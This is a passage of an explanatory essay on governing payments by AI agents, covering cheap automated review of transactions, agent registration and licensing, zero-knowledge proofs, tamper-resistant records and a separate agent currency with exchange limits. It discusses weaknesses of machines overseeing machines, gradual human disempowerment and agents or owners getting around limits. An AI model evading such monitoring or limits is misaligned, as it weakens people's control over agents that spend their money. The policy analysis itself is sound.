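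The order of these checks matters because an AI review can cost nearly as much as a small payment. Suppose a review costs 1.5 cents, the cost of running a cheap model on a research question in the Agent Money Benchmark. Reviewing every two-cent lookup would add 75% to its price. If a simple program checked every payment and sent only one in 100 to the AI reviewer, the reviews would add an average of 0.015 cents to each lookup. The program would also cost something, but much less than a model. Honest users would notice holds more than the added cost, because an agent that needs a figure within seconds can't wait for a false alarm to be resolved.

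An unsupervised payment system could undercut a supervised one by the cost of the checks. Many buyers would probably pay a few hundredths of a cent for protection, but a fraudster wouldn't, so the law might have to require some checks.

The main objection is that machines would be supervising machines. If the overseer and the agent use the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Critch's automated banks send reports to regulators, but those reports don't keep people in control. Human reviewers who see only the cases that software sends them could miss a problem that the software doesn't recognize. They would also need to inspect ordinary payments at random and have the power to change the rules.

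### Knowing whose agent it is

Another proposal is to require every agent that trades to have an identifiable owner. Tomašev and colleagues would let regulators revoke an agent's credentials, and say that the law could even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents in fields such as law and finance may need a digital version of an occupational license, and that developers may have to build agents that trade only through approved platforms or protocols.

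Registration would bring back some of the set-up costs that permissionless rails avoid. A large company would hardly notice, but a developer who sells a data tool for a fraction of a cent per call might give up. Registration would also threaten privacy if anyone could connect an agent's purchases with its owner's name. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it had enough money for a purchase without showing its balance, and presumably that it had a registered owner without naming them. But after a fraud, the police would still need the owner's name, so somebody would have to keep it and decide when to release it.

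The people who run a registry also have to decide how long to keep records of bad behavior. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be on a blacklist forever. But they also cite a theoretical result that when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants, though it can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives. That result is a reason to make agents' records hard to alter, since an owner can keep an agent running for as long as it is useful.

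Registration helps most when an agent has done something illegal and a victim needs to find its owner. It helps much less with gradual disempowerment. In that case, millions of owners each make a legal and sensible decision to supervise their agents a little less, and identifying them all wouldn't give anyone a reason to sue.

### Keeping some distance between agents' money and ours

The most ambitious proposal is to limit how much money can move between markets for agents and the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with each other. They call it permeable if it and the outside economy can easily affect each other. They think we are heading toward an unplanned and very permeable sandbox economy, in which a crash in the agents' markets could spread to everyone else.

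A separate currency for agents could slow the spread. Suppose the investor exchanges $100 for agent currency, which the investor's agent uses to buy data from other agents. The sellers can convert their earnings to dollars only through an exchange that people supervise, and only up to a limit. If a software fault made prices in the agent market swing wildly, the investor could lose the $100 but not their savings. Tomašev and colleagues also think that giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, could make markets fairer. They acknowledge that a more capable agent might still get more with its equal share.

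The protection also makes the currency less useful. The data company pays its staff in dollars, so it would probably charge more in a currency it couldn't freely exchange, or refuse it altogether. Tomašev and colleagues say that a completely sealed agent economy "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A higher exchange limit makes the currency more useful but lets more of a crash spread to the ordinary economy.

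The main objection is that nobody can create this separation alone. Suppose a company could save $1,000 a year by letting its agents trade directly in dollars, and doing so raised the chance of a $10 billion crash by one in a million. The expected damage would be $10,000, ten times the saving, but nearly all of it would fall on other people. The company would have good reason to go ahead, and so would every other company in the same position. Agents already buy from each other in ordinary USDC, so a separate currency would also have to displace one that works.

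A law could change the company's decision, but only in the countries that passed it. Kulveit and colleagues raise this problem about restrictions on AI in general. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind countries whose people have less control. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps and say that success would depend on international coordination.

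Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small, supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery fleet. Such a trial could measure how much useful trade an exchange limit prevents and how quickly agents or their owners get around it. It couldn't show whether businesses would move to another country to avoid the limit.
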